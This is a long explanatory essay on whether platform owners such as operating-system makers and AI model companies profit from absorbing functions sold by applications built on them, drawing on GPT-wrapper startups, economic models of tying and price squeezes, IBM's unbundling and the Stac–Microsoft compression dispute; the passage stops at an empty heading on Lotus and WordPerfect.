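# Do platforms absorb the value of new capabilities? Operating systems, AI models and the products built on them

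## What does it mean for a platform to absorb an application?

A software platform is a product that other firms build on. Operating systems such as Windows and Android are platforms, and so are cloud services and the AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to. An application runs on somebody else's platform and does a job for its user. Sometimes a platform absorbs a function that other firms had been selling separately, because its owner builds that function in. For example, phone owners once had to download an app to use the camera's flash as a torch, but phones now have a button for it.

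Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many investors and founders have expected the companies that train AI models to absorb the products built on those models. That expectation mixes the engineering question of where a function ends up with the financial question of who profits from it.

### The layers and what passes between them

Engineers picture software as a stack, in which each layer uses the one beneath it. *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?* (2023), from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, divides the AI stack into three layers: infrastructure (chips, and the cloud companies that rent out computers), models, and applications. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Who Profits the Most From Generative AI?* also has separate layers for data and for fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a narrower task. In the older personal computer stack, the operating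 system sits roughly where the model sits in the AI stack.

| Layer | Saving a file in a text editor | Writing an advertisement with Copy.ai |
|---|---|---|
| User | Anyone with a laptop | A small business owner |
| Application | The editor | Copy.ai |
| Operating system or model | Windows, macOS or Linux | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Cloud | None | Rented servers |
| Chips | The laptop's processor | Processors in a data center |

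When the user of a text editor presses Save, the editor sends the text to the operating system through a request called a system call. The operating system finds room on the disk, runs the hardware and returns either a confirmation or an error number. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* lists several hundred such calls, for tasks such as opening files, sending data over a network and reading the clock. With these calls, the editor's maker never has to write code for a particular brand of disk. The user paid the editor's maker once and paid for the operating system as part of the price of the laptop, and no money changes hands when the user presses Save.

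Copy.ai, a program for writing marketing text, worked differently. Its co-founder Chris Lu described the process to Jan-Erik Asplund in late 2022 (*Chris Lu, co-founder of Copy.ai, on the future of generative AI*). When a user asked for a product description, for example, Copy.ai sent a request to OpenAI's model, which generated the text in a data center, and then showed the user the result. Copy.ai recorded whether the user copied or saved the text, and trained later versions of its models on the answers that people liked.

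Copy.ai did pay OpenAI for every request. Asplund put OpenAI's charge at $16 for 100,000 words and Copy.ai's price at about $99. After including storage and computing costs, Asplund estimated Copy.ai's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying the product) at 60 to 65%. Lu did not confirm the estimate but called the margin "pretty solid" and said staff were the biggest cost, followed by OpenAI. If OpenAI drove Copy.ai out of business, it would lose these fees, so it would come out ahead only if it earned more than that from the same customers.

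### Terms

Software people use the word "platform" loosely. *How will OpenAI compete?*, a February 2026 essay by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, points out that Google Cloud, Apple's App Store, Amazon Marketplace and even TikTok are all called platforms although they have little in common. The essay also cites a stricter definition from Bill Gates, that a platform creates more value for its partners than for itself. Because this definition assumes that partners get more of the value, it can't be used to ask whether platforms take their partners' profits. The broader sense, a product that other firms build on, is more useful here.

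An application and its platform are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable to someone who has both. An application programming interface (API) lets one program call another, and model companies sell access to their models through APIs. A wrapper is a product whose main function comes from another firm's model. Wrappers range from a web page with a text box to a product with years of engineering around the model.

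Value capture is the part of a product's value that a firm keeps as profit. Suppose 100,000 words from Copy.ai were worth $150 to a customer who paid $99. The customer keeps $51 of value, $16 goes to OpenAI as revenue, and Copy.ai has $83 left to cover its other costs and any profit. OpenAI has to pay for chips and electricity out of its $16. Each firm's revenue is much easier to observe than its profit, and the customer's $51 isn't recorded in any accounts.

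### Three claims

People who predict that platforms will absorb applications usually make three claims at once:

1. Functions move down into the platform.
2. The firms that used to sell those functions lose their profits.
3. The platform owner gains those profits.

A made-up example shows how these can differ. A small firm sells a $30 utility that searches the files on a computer. One million people buy it, and it is worth $50 to them on average. Support and other costs come to $5 a copy, which leaves the firm a profit of $25 million. Another four million people don't buy the utility because it is worth only about $5 to each of them. Then the owner of the operating system spends $3 million on an equally good search function and gives it to all five million people in a free update, and the small firm's sales fall to zero.

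| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' gain, beyond what they pay | $20 million | $70 million | +$50 million |
| Utility maker's profit | $25 million | $0 | −$25 million |
| System owner's profit from the function | $0 | −$3 million | −$3 million |
| Total | $45 million | $67 million | +$22 million |

The system now includes the function, and the utility maker has lost the $25 million it used to earn, but the system owner is $3 million worse off. Users gain, because former buyers save the $30 they used to pay and four million others get something they had gone without. To come out $25 million ahead, the system owner would have to collect an extra $5.60 from each of the five million users, through a higher price for the system or in some other way. Whether it can do so depends on how it prices the system and on its competitors. If a rival system adds free file search in the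 same year, neither owner will probably be able to charge for it.

A platform's owner can also gain without absorbing anything. If OpenAI had doubled its charge to Copy.ai from $16 to $32 per 100,000 words, the extra $16 would have gone from Copy.ai to OpenAI, even though each company's product still did the same things. This assumes that Copy.ai could neither raise its own price nor switch to another model. Lu thought it could switch, told Asplund that the firm would use whichever models were best, and welcomed competition among their suppliers. OpenAI had in fact just cut its prices by 66%.

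### Where "thin wrapper" came from

"Wrapper" is an old and neutral programming term. Programs usually make system calls through small functions in a software library, called wrappers. The Linux man-pages describe these functions as often "quite thin", since many do little except copy values to the right place and pass on the result. Some do more. The wrapper for shortening a file, for example, first checks which of two system calls the machine supports.

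"Wrapper" became a criticism when people applied it to companies. Lu recalled people asking of the early Copy.ai, "aren't you just a wrapper around GPT-3?", and admitted that it was at the start, since the founders had launched it in two weeks. By late 2022 the firm was running 20 or 30 fine-tuned models. In August 2023 a blog post by the software vendor Command AI, *How to differentiate a thin GPT wrapper from a THICK GPT wrapper* (2023), defined a GPT wrapper as a product in which the model supplies "the vast majority of the magic". The implied criticism was that anyone with access to the same API could build the same product. A year later the founder of Consensus, a search engine for scientific papers, wrote in Fortune (2024) that "a thin GPT wrapper" was the worst insult an AI startup could receive.

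Jasper became the standard example of an application absorbed by its platform. It began selling marketing text written with GPT-3 in January 2021, and in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which did much the same job for free. Jasper's chief executive, Dave Rogenmoser, called Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about it, according to Turing Post's *Jasper AI*. OpenAI soon added a paid version, ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month. In January 2024, three-quarters of Jasper's customers were paying $80 a month, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT Store Is Not the End of Thin-Wrapper GPT Startups*.

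Those prices provide a real version of the file-search example. When an $80 customer leaves Jasper for ChatGPT Plus, Jasper loses $80 a month and the customer saves $60. OpenAI gains $20, minus what Jasper had been paying it to serve that customer. OpenAI therefore gains at most a quarter of the revenue Jasper loses, even in a case that people cite as a plain example of a model company crushing a wrapper. Many customers also stayed with Jasper. The Algorithmic Bridge attributed this to ease of use, because marketers would pay extra for a product that required no skill in writing prompts.

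"Thin" describes how little a firm has added to the model. It is a fair guide to how easily somebody could copy the product, but a poorer guide to profit. Evans has remarked that the several hundred business applications in a typical large American company are all thin wrappers around SQL, the standard language for querying databases. He also calls the ChatGPT app thin, since it adds little more than a box for typing and a box for answers to OpenAI's own model.

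### How far up the stack?

The SQL remark comes from Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (February 5, 2026), in which Evans also asked, "how far up the stack do the foundation models go?" (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that many products share.) One possibility is that a software firm suddenly finds that ChatGPT does what its product did. Evans was more interested in the possibility that the borders between kinds of software will shift, and firms that sold different things will start to sell the same one. Applications would then absorb one another, and the model company might only supply the model.

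"How far up" is about where functions will end up. Evans doubts that profits will follow them to the model companies, but that is a separate argument and needs its own evidence.

If functions were moving into the platform, people would use the platform alone for jobs that used to require another product, and would stop using that product. An announcement by the platform is weak evidence of this. In November 2023 OpenAI said it would open a store for custom versions of ChatGPT, and founders declared their own companies dead. One of them, Özgür Oğul Koca, had built a wrapper in about ten days and told Fast Company Middle East that the blow was no surprise (*OpenAI's GPT store might not have killed the company*). But a year later, the general view was that custom GPTs had failed to find a market, according to Latent.Space's *Why GPT Wrappers Are Good, Actually* (2024). The claim that functions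 are moving into the platform would also look weak if applications gained new functions as fast as the platform absorbed old ones.

The best evidence of makers' losses would be their profits before and after the platform owner added the function, compared with the profits of similar firms whose functions the owner did not add. The comparison is needed because startups fail for many reasons. The Algorithmic Bridge argued that most thin wrappers would have failed anyway, in a market crowded with near-identical products. Valuations are a poor substitute for profits because they reflect what investors expect. Jasper's valuation fell by $0.3 billion in 2023, while by November 2024 investors valued the wrappers Perplexity, Harvey, Cognition and Cursor at more than $2 billion each. If a maker's profits held up for years after the platform offered the same function free, that would count against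 the claim that makers lose profits when a platform adds their function.

The platform owner's gain is the hardest of the three to establish. Growth in total revenue does not prove it, since a model company's revenue would rise in a booming market whether or not it absorbed anything. The evidence has to show that absorbing the function let the owner charge a higher price, win new customers, or keep customers who would otherwise have left for a rival. If the price stays the same and rivals add the function too, the gain has probably gone to users. In slides from May, Evans (2026) uses mobile networks to warn against assuming that the lower layer captures the value. The networks are a trillion-dollar industry and carry everybody's data, but other companies built the services that people use on their phones and captured the value of those services. The networks mostly did not absorb these services,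 so the comparison is better evidence about owning an indispensable layer than about what an owner earns by absorbing the layer above.

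## When does absorbing a function pay the platform owner?

The system owner in the file-search example lost money because it added a function without raising its price. An owner that can raise its price may do better. Economists usually study this question using two products that people buy together, and one small example can illustrate most of their arguments.

### Two prices for one purchase

Suppose a platform and an application are useless without each other, and neither costs anything to supply. If their combined price is P dollars, Q = 12 − P million people buy the pair, so nobody buys at $12 and each dollar off the price adds a million buyers.

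Suppose first that a different monopolist sells each product. The owner charges *a* and the application maker charges *b*, so the owner earns *a* × (12 − *a* − *b*) million dollars. That profit is zero when *a* is 0 or 12 − *b*, and it peaks halfway between, at *a* = (12 − *b*)/2. By the same reasoning, the maker's best price is *b* = (12 − *a*)/2. Both equations hold only when *a* and *b* are both 4. Users then pay a total of $8, four million of them buy, and each firm earns $16 million. Buyers' gains range from $4, for the buyer who would have paid $12, down to almost nothing. The average gain is $2, for a total of $8 million.

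Now suppose the owner writes an equally good application and gives it away. The maker can no longer charge anything, and the owner's best price becomes (12 − 0)/2 = $6. Six million people buy, the owner earns $36 million, and users gain $3 each on average, or $18 million in total.

| | Separate monopolists | Owner gives away a copy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of platform | $4 | $6 | +$2 |
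| Price of application | $4 | $0 | −$4 |
| Owner's profit | $16 million | $36 million | +$20 million |
| Maker's profit | $16 million | $0 | −$16 million |
| Users' gain | $8 million | $18 million | +$10 million |

The owner gains more than the maker loses. When a separate monopolist raises its price, it ignores the sales the other firm loses, so together they charge $8 when a total of $6 would earn them more. Farrell and Katz (2000), in *Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets*, note that economists usually credit this point to Cournot, who published it in 1838. The owner would spend up to $20 million to write the copy. It could instead buy the maker for between $16 million and $20 million, which would leave both firms better off.

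The example favors absorption by assuming that everyone who buys the platform wants the application. Most people who buy an operating system have no use for any particular program that runs on it. If the owner adds the program and raises the price for everybody, it loses some of those people. Absorption therefore pays best for functions that nearly all users want.

### The one-monopoly-profit argument

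Suppose instead that several firms make equally good applications, and that competition drives their price down to cost, which is zero here. The owner charges $6 for the platform and earns $36 million without writing an application. If it made everyone take its own application at $2, it would have to cut the platform's price to $4, because a total price of $6 earns the most.

Scholars in the University of Chicago tradition used this argument against the courts, which had long treated tying as a way to turn one monopoly into two. Tying means selling one product only to people who also take another. The scholars replied that there was only one monopoly profit to earn. Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, quotes Richard Posner's example of a firm with a monopoly on computers. A customer will pay up to $1 for a computation that needs one second of machine time and ten punch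 cards. If cards sell for 1 cent each on the open market, the firm can charge 90 cents for the second. If it forces customers to buy its own cards at 10 cents each, it has to give the machine time away.

How much a platform owner can profit from absorbing a function depends on how much the function's makers were earning above their costs. A monopoly owner gains very little by absorbing one that many near-identical products already provide, because the price it charges for the platform already includes what users would have paid for them.

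Whinston accepted the arithmetic but objected to the critics' assumption that the market for the second product was perfectly competitive, with no economies of scale. A tie can't drive anybody out of business in such a market, so the critics could not use their models to test the courts' worry that tying would do so. The assumption fits applications poorly because most software is expensive to write and almost free to copy.

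### A copy that nobody uses

An application maker's product is usually somewhat better than the alternatives. Suppose that the owner's free copy is worth $2 less to every user than the original. The maker can then charge up to $2 before users switch to the copy. If it charges $2 (or a cent less), the owner's best price for the platform is (12 − 2)/2 = $5. Five million people buy the platform and the original application. Nobody uses the copy, but the owner's profit still rises from $16 million to $25 million.

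| Copy is worth less than the original by | Application price | Platform price | Owner's profit | Maker's profit | Users' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $4 | $4 | $16 million | $16 million | $8 million |
| $3 | $3 | $4.50 | $20.3 million | $13.5 million | $10.1 million |
| $2 | $2 | $5 | $25 million | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| $1 | $1 | $5.50 | $30.3 million | $5.5 million | $15.1 million |
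| $0 | $0 | $6 | $36 million | $0 | $18 million |

*Why Tie A Product Consumers Do Not Use?* (Carlton, Gans and Waldman, 2007) gives this sort of transfer from a rival as one reason for a practice that otherwise looks wasteful. Usage figures can therefore mislead, because a built-in function with hardly any users may still have forced down the price of the leading application.

Farrell and Katz call it a squeeze when an owner pushes down the price of a complement so that it can charge more for the platform. In an investment squeeze, the owner keeps improving its own version so that the maker of a better one has to cut its price. Narrowing the gap between the two versions from $2 to $1 in the table adds $5.25 million to the owner's profit, even though every buyer still uses the original application.

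A platform owner can carry out a price squeeze without copying the maker's product. Suppose the owner commits to a price before the maker sets one. It announces $6, knowing that the maker's best reply will be (12 − 6)/2 = $3. The pair now costs $9, and three million people buy it. The owner earns $18 million, $2 million more than when the two set prices at the same time, while the maker's profit drops to $9 million and users' gain to $4.5 million. This is quite different from absorption, because no function has moved into the platform and users are worse off.

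The owner can also threaten to deny access to the platform unless the application's price is low. In Farrell and Katz's model, making that threat can be profitable, but carrying it out never is, because the owner makes its money on the platform and sells more platforms when a better application is available.

### When it pays to drive the maker out

The same logic applies if the owner locks out the original application. If the copy is worth $2 less than the original, the most anyone will then pay for the platform and copy together is $10. The owner charges $5, sells to five million people and earns $25 million, as before. The maker loses its $10 million, and no one else receives it.

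Whinston proved a general version of this result. If the platform is essential for every use of the application, and people need one of each, the owner never gains by using tying to drive out a rival application maker. It can even lose, because a rival application that appeals to different users brings in extra platform sales. The result holds even when applications have economies of scale and only a few firms make them.

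This stops holding when users can switch to another platform. Suppose a free rival platform is worth $3 less to everyone than the owner's, and the owner's copy of the application is now as good as the original but runs only on the owner's platform. While the independent application is on sale, competition between the two systems holds the owner's price to $3. Nine million people buy, and the owner earns $27 million. If the independent maker shuts down, the rival platform has no application to run. The owner can then raise its price to $6 and earn $36 million, while users' gain falls from $40.5 million to $18 million.

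In Whinston's model, the platform owner's application and the rival application appeal to different users, so the rival's maker could survive ordinary competition. If the owner sells only a bundle, it also loses a platform sale whenever a customer chooses the rival application. It therefore cuts the bundle's price to win those customers, which may leave the maker with too little profit to stay in business. For this to drive the maker out, the maker must believe that the owner will stick to the bundle. Whinston treats product design as one of the main ways to make that commitment, because a function built into the product is expensive to remove, while a price is easy to change.

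Whinston's other exception concerns applications that some people use without buying the platform. His example is replacement parts, which people buy for machines they already own. If a parts maker loses its sales to new buyers because of a tie, it may be unable to cover its fixed costs, and the platform owner then has the replacement market to itself. Software upgrades raise a similar problem. In a presentation for the US Justice Department, Waldman points out that when durable products are sold over several periods, even the owner of an essential platform may gain from exclusion, because the platform's price today can't fully capture profits on applications sold later.

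Carlton and Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, considered a more distant threat, that an application maker could later become a platform owner. Their argument is easiest to see over two years, again with a copy worth $2 less than the original. In the first year the owner earns $25 million whether or not it locks the original out, so it has no immediate reason to do so. But suppose the application costs its maker $16 million to develop, and that for another $9 million the maker could launch an equally good platform in the second year.

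With both products, the maker could charge $2 for the pair in year two, sell it to ten million people and earn $20 million, while the owner would earn nothing. With the $10 million from year one, the maker would take in $30 million against costs of $25 million, so it would go ahead. If the maker expects the owner to lock it out in year one, it can expect only the $20 million, which is less than its costs, so it never starts. The owner then earns $25 million each year. Users gain $12.5 million in year two, instead of the $50 million they would have gained with the new platform. Waldman has said that the argument in some sense formalizes the Justice Department's case against Microsoft over Netscape's browser.

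These exceptions all apply only when a platform's hold on its customers is incomplete or might not last. A completely secure monopolist could shut applications out but usually has no reason to. Facing rivals may give an owner a reason, though it also leaves the owner with less power to do so.

*Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2011) describes how a platform owner can use bundling to attack another platform. Network effects make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it or build for it, so a rival normally needs a revolutionary improvement to displace an established platform. An enveloper can do so without one by adding the target's function to a platform that already has many of the same users. For example, film distributors might support a media player because viewers have it, while viewers install it because distributors support it. If a phone maker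 then ships its own player on every phone, distributors can reach those viewers without the old player, and the network effect starts to benefit the phone maker.

Eisenmann and colleagues sort these attacks by whether the two platforms are complements, weak substitutes or functionally unrelated. A bundle of unrelated products can earn more than selling them separately, even if it excludes no rivals. Suppose one customer would pay $8 for the first product and $2 for the second, and another customer would pay the reverse. Sold separately, the products earn at most $16, from one sale of each at $8. A bundle priced at $10 sells to both customers and earns $20.

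### Why an owner might hold back

In the cases so far where the owner copies an application, somebody has already invented it. Suppose instead that a maker must first spend $10 million to invent it. If the maker expects to earn $16 million, it builds the application and makes a profit of $6 million. If it foresees a free, perfect copy, it expects to lose its $10 million and doesn't build the application. The platform is useless without one, so the owner earns nothing when it could have earned $16 million.

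If the owner could have invented the application itself, it would have cleared $26 million without needing the maker. The owner would like to promise not to copy applications that it wouldn't have thought of or couldn't have built, but once such an application exists, breaking the promise is worth $20 million. An inferior copy does less harm. In the table, a copy worth $2 less than the original leaves the maker with exactly the $10 million it needs. If the maker had expected a better copy, it wouldn't have invented the application.

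Farrell and Katz show that squeezes can discourage research even when they don't stop it. In one example, two firms try to improve the same complement, and each can raise its chance of success by spending more. When research costs are moderate, two independent makers each spend enough for a one-in-three chance. If the platform owner merges with one of them, the merged firm's chance rises to one in two and the remaining independent's falls to one in four. The merging firms' joint profit rises by about 12%, the independent's falls by 44%, and the total value created, after research costs, falls by 6%. The owner does more research than before, but partly to force the other firm's price down, which creates nothing new.

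In *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, Gawer and Henderson (2007) found that Intel did not believe it had the capabilities to enter every market for products that make its microprocessors more useful. It therefore needed many other firms to enter, and those firms had good reason to fear that Intel would squeeze them afterwards. Intel tried to reassure them through its organizational structure and internal processes, which Gawer and Henderson interpret as ways of committing not to squeeze them.

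A company's organization chart can reassure its partners because it shapes each division's incentives. A division that answers only for chip sales has little to gain by taking a partner's profits and benefits when partners keep inventing, while a division with its own profit target in the partner's market has the opposite incentive. Reorganizing a company is also slower and more visible than breaking a verbal promise. The study is good evidence that a large platform owner took the problem seriously, but weaker evidence on how many inventions the fear of copying prevents, because nobody can count the products that were never started. An owner's entry doesn't always discourage firms already in the market. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* links Google's 2015 move into Android photo apps to more innovation by other makers.

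### How long to wait

An owner may do best to leave an application alone for some years and then absorb it. Parker and Van Alstyne (2018), in *Innovation, Openness, and Platform Control*, modeled how long the owner should wait. In their model, innovation is sequential, so one developer's work can become material for the next. The owner chooses how much of its platform to open and how long developers keep the rights to what they build. Both the developers and the owner earn royalties while those rights last, and other developers can build on the work once the rights expire. In an early draft, Parker and Van Alstyne (2013) described the trade-off in terms of bundling. Bundling early destroys developers' profits, but bundling late delays the spillovers that make the platform grow.

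A much simpler calculation, using the prices from the running example, illustrates the timing. Suppose a platform lasts ten years and many applications could be invented for it, each with a market like the one above. Their invention costs are spread evenly between zero and $160 million. The owner promises to wait T years before giving away a perfect copy of each application. A maker earns $16 million a year until then, or 16T million dollars in all, so makers build only the applications that cost less than that to invent, which are a fraction T/10 of the total.

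Each application that gets built earns the owner $16 million a year before absorption and $36 million a year after it:

16T + 36 × (10 − T) = 360 − 20T

Multiplying by the share that gets built gives the owner's average profit per possible application:

(T/10) × (360 − 20T) = 36T − 2T²

The owner earns the most, $162 million per possible application, when it waits nine years before absorbing a function (T = 9). It earns $160 million if it never absorbs anything, and nothing if it absorbs everything immediately, because then nobody builds anything. With these numbers, the power to absorb adds only about 1% to the earnings of an owner that has to keep inventors interested.

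The answer is different if no application costs more than $80 million to invent. Developers will then build all of them if the owner waits five years before absorbing each one. The owner earns $260 million on each, compared with $160 million if it never absorbs them. By this reasoning, a product like Copy.ai's, which its founders launched in two weeks, needs very little protection from absorption.

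Spillovers also make it worthwhile to absorb a function sooner. If every absorbed function earned the owner a further $10 million a year from new applications built on it, the best time to absorb one would be after seven years and eight months. Developers may mind this less than expected, since Parker and Van Alstyne found that they can prefer a platform with an owner to an unmanaged open standard, even though they give up the rights to their applications.

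Whether absorbing a function pays also depends on the number of developers. *Platform Ecosystems* (Parker, Van Alstyne and Jiang, 2016) found in a related model that as the number of developers grows, firms choose to rely on outside innovation through open contracts instead of doing the work themselves. One firm's staff can try only a limited number of ideas, and an owner with thousands of outside developers has more to lose by scaring them away.

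All of this assumes that developers believe the announced date. In year three the owner would still earn more by absorbing a successful application immediately, as in the simpler example, so it needs something like Intel's commitments to make its promise credible.

### Making complements cheap

The owner can also raise its earnings from $16 million to $36 million without writing a copy, if competition among other firms drives the price of the application down to zero. *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), by the programmer Joel Spolsky, presents this as advice: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." A commodity is a product so similar to its rivals that buyers choose on price alone.

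Spolsky's best example is the personal computer. IBM built its PC from standard parts and published the details that other firms needed to make add-ons, which soon became cheap and plentiful. But Microsoft had been careful not to give IBM an exclusive license to the operating system, so it could also sell it to Compaq and the many other firms that cloned the PC. Those firms competed until they earned very little on PCs, and lower prices meant more sales of MS-DOS. In the running example's terms, competition cut the price of the complement from $4 to zero and let Microsoft charge $6 for the operating system without having to build a computer.

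Spolsky uses the same reasoning to explain why large companies pay programmers to write software that anyone can use for free. IBM was becoming a consulting firm, and customers who spend less on software need more consulting. His evidence is a set of stories that fit the theory, except for one that he admits fits badly. Netscape gave away its browser's code, which should have helped it sell server software, but Spolsky thinks its managers probably had no such plan.

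Keeping complements cheap discourages invention, as absorbing them does. Makers that compete prices down to cost can't recover the $10 million it takes to invent something, so the strategy suits complements that need little further invention or that somebody else will pay to improve.

Software is also harder to turn into a commodity than hardware. When Spolsky moved hard drives from IBM computers to Dell computers, they worked at once. But he kept his old browser, even though he preferred Mozilla's features, because he was used to pressing Alt+D to reach the address bar. A user who would pay $2 to avoid learning a new program will value a perfect free copy at $2 less than the original. In the table, that $2 difference alone leaves the application maker with $10 million.

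An application maker can profit from the same strategy if platforms become the commodity. Suppose the application runs on two identical platforms. Competition drives the platforms' price to zero, and the application maker charges $6 and earns the entire $36 million. If both platform owners respond by adding a perfect free copy of the application, the maker loses its profit, but neither owner can charge for the addition without losing its customers to the other. Twelve million people then get both products free, and the whole $72 million of value goes to users.

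## What did mainframe and PC operating systems absorb?

Functions have moved out of platforms as well as into them. Until 1969 IBM, which dominated the mainframe market, included the operating system in the price of a machine, along with programs for payroll, stock control and industries such as banking and insurance. Personal computers, by contrast, started with a bare operating system and thousands of separate programs.

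### IBM starts charging for software

In the 1960s, companies selling programs for IBM mainframes had to compete with programs that seemed to cost nothing. *Development and Structure of the International Software Industry, 1950-1990* (Campbell-Kelly, 1995) describes one such company, Informatics. In 1967 it launched Mark IV, a file management program (an early kind of database), for $30,000. By late 1968 it had made 44 sales. That December IBM announced that it would price software separately from hardware, and by the following spring 170 sites had installed Mark IV. Installations reached 300 in 1970 and 600 in 1973, and by 1983 the program had brought in more than $100 million.

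IBM's announcement helped firms like Informatics by taking away a free substitute. Sales rose so quickly that customers were probably also getting used to paying for software. In the 1960s American life insurers had largely made do with IBM's free programs. By 1972 they could choose from 275 packages sold by 81 vendors.

Nobody has established why IBM stopped bundling its software. People at IBM pointed to costs, since software had grown from about a twentieth of the company's research and development spending in 1960 to about a third in 1969, and customers were paying for it whether they used it or not. But the Justice Department was already investigating IBM, and a small firm called Applied Data Research had sued the company over flowcharting software. The Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product* calls that suit a factor in the decision. Consultants working for IBM's antitrust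 team found no link between the investigation and the decision. Several rival manufacturers kept bundling for a few years to win customers from IBM, which suggests that bundling still made commercial sense.

Unbundling probably sped up the growth of the packaged-software industry, but Campbell-Kelly thinks a thriving one would have developed without IBM's decision. During the 1960s computers became about a hundred times more powerful, while programmers became two or three times more productive at best, so most companies could no longer afford to write all the software they needed.

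IBM also did well with separately priced software. Its products were often mediocre, but existing users tended to stay with them, and IBM could lease a program for a few hundred dollars a month when smaller firms needed the full price upfront. In 1992 it sold $11.36 billion of software, nearly four times as much as Microsoft. A platform owner can evidently make good money by taking a function out of the platform and charging for it.

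### What moved into MS-DOS and Windows

Microsoft's MS-DOS came with nearly every IBM-compatible PC. It managed files and started programs, and other firms sold utilities that did much of what it didn't do. In *LA Law*, a 1994 article for programmers, Schulman names the memory managers QEMM and 386MAX and the disk tools Norton Utilities and PC Tools among many products that relied on undocumented parts of MS-DOS or Windows. From 1991, Microsoft built such functions into its operating systems.

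| Function | Independent product | Date absorbed | What happened to its maker | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory management | QEMM | 1991, MS-DOS 5 | Quarterdeck sold it for some years more, until Symantec bought the company | Users |
| Disk compression | Stacker | 1993, MS-DOS 6 | Stac cut jobs, sued, and received a $43 million license fee | Users, and Microsoft if compression sold enough upgrades |
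| Disk repair | Norton Utilities, PC Tools | 1993, MS-DOS 6.2 | Symantec, which owned Norton, bought the maker of PC Tools in 1994 | Users |
| Internet connection | Trumpet Winsock | 1995, Windows 95 | It lost most of its market | Users and internet providers |
| Antivirus | Norton AntiVirus | 1993, MS-DOS 6; again in 2012, Windows 8 | Symantec and its successor kept selling it | Users |

The last column is mostly inference. Users no longer had to buy these functions separately, but Microsoft's accounts don't list what each one earned because the company did not charge for them individually.

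In some rows, the need for the product was also disappearing. Memory managers existed because MS-DOS ran ordinary programs in the first 640 kilobytes of memory, and a utility like QEMM made room there by moving drivers out. Windows 95 mostly solved that problem, so demand for QEMM would have faded even if MS-DOS had never included a memory manager.

Antivirus software followed a different path. Microsoft licensed the scanner in MS-DOS 6 from a competitor, Central Point, the maker of PC Tools. But a scanner needs an up-to-date list of known viruses to work well, and Microsoft left the function out of Windows 95. It later built antivirus with automatic updates into Windows 8, though people still buy Norton.

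### Stac against Microsoft

Disk compression is the best documented of the five because the dispute over it went to court. According to *Double Trouble* (Smith, 2018), a 40-megabyte hard drive cost $1,200 in 1989. In 1990 Stac Electronics, a small Californian firm, released Stacker, which could nearly double the capacity of such a drive. When a program saved data, Stacker replaced any string of characters that repeated a recent one with a short reference to the earlier string, then encoded the result more compactly. When a program read the data back, Stacker restored the original.

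Microsoft spent several months of 1992 negotiating to license Stac's technology for MS-DOS 6, but the talks failed. Gary Clow, who ran Stac, told InfoWorld magazine that Microsoft had demanded the product for nothing and threatened to go to a competitor and put Stac out of business if it refused. Stac sued in January 1993, so this account comes from one side of a lawsuit.

MS-DOS 6 went on sale that year with a compression program called DoubleSpace. Stac had gone public at $12 a share, and the price fell to $3 after Microsoft announced it was shipping DoubleSpace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft Loses Patent Lawsuit, Must Pay Rival $120 Million*. Stacker made up about 85% of Stac's business. Clow said in the Associated Press' *Microsoft Loses Patent Suit* (1994) that the company had laid off about 20% of its staff. Tech Monitor put the layoffs at 40 people.

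Stac's revenue was $37 million in the year to September 1993. In the next quarter it was $6.1 million, about a third below that year's quarterly average. Tech Monitor described the quarter's sales as up 50%, which is probably a slip for down 50%, because a rise would mean Stac had sold far less before MS-DOS 6 came out than afterwards.

Many users thought DoubleSpace was the worse product. Some reported corrupted disks, and in November 1993 PC Magazine asked, "Is It Safe?" But a free copy can hurt sales of a utility that cost $100 or more even if it isn't as good as the original.

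On February 23, 1994, a federal jury in Los Angeles found that Microsoft had infringed Stac's patents, though not willfully, and awarded Stac $120 million. The jurors said they had allowed about $5.50 for each copy of MS-DOS 6, and Microsoft had shipped about 22 million copies, which comes to roughly $120 million. Schulman, a paid consultant to Stac during the case, reported that Stac had asked for $10 million less.

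The same jury awarded Microsoft $13.6 million after finding that Stac had misappropriated a trade secret. The secret was an undocumented interface that MS-DOS 6 used to load DoubleSpace very early in startup. Stac's programmers worked out the interface by examining MS-DOS with a debugger and made Stacker 3.1 load the same way. Schulman found the decision odd, because the makers of Norton Utilities, QEMM and many other products had used undocumented interfaces for years and Microsoft had never called those trade secrets.

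Microsoft released MS-DOS 6.21 without compression. Tech Monitor reported that in June a judge permanently barred the company from selling the infringing versions and ordered it to recall unsold copies from dealers worldwide. By then Microsoft had MS-DOS 6.22, which included a different compression program called DriveSpace, but according to Tech Monitor, it settled because of doubts that DriveSpace was safe from Stac's patents.

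Stac Electronics and Microsoft's *License Agreement* (1994), dated June 20, set Microsoft's fee at $43 million, payable at $1 million a month until January 1998. Microsoft also paid $39.9 million for preferred stock that it could convert into 4.44 million Stac shares at $9 each. Of the $82.9 million total, only the $43 million fee was for using the patents, and it was a little over a third of the jury's award. Stac also got a license to the early-loading interface.

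The fee was less than 1% of the $4.649 billion in sales that Microsoft reports for fiscal 1994, and less than $2 for each copy of MS-DOS 6 it had shipped by the time of the verdict. It is unclear whether compression earned Microsoft more than that. Bill Gates launched MS-DOS 6 in a T-shirt that read "We came, we saw, we doubled," so the company evidently expected compression to sell upgrades, which would let it charge existing users for the new function. But people buying new PCs would have got MS-DOS with or without compression.

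For Stac the fee was a little more than one year's revenue. Even without DoubleSpace, people probably wouldn't have gone on buying Stacker for very long, because by the time Windows 95 came out, gigabyte drives were well established and quickly getting cheaper. So Microsoft may have taken only two or three good years of sales from Stac. In the late 1990s Stac split into Hifn, which kept the hardware business and the patents, and Previo, which kept the software.

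### Lotus and WordPerfect

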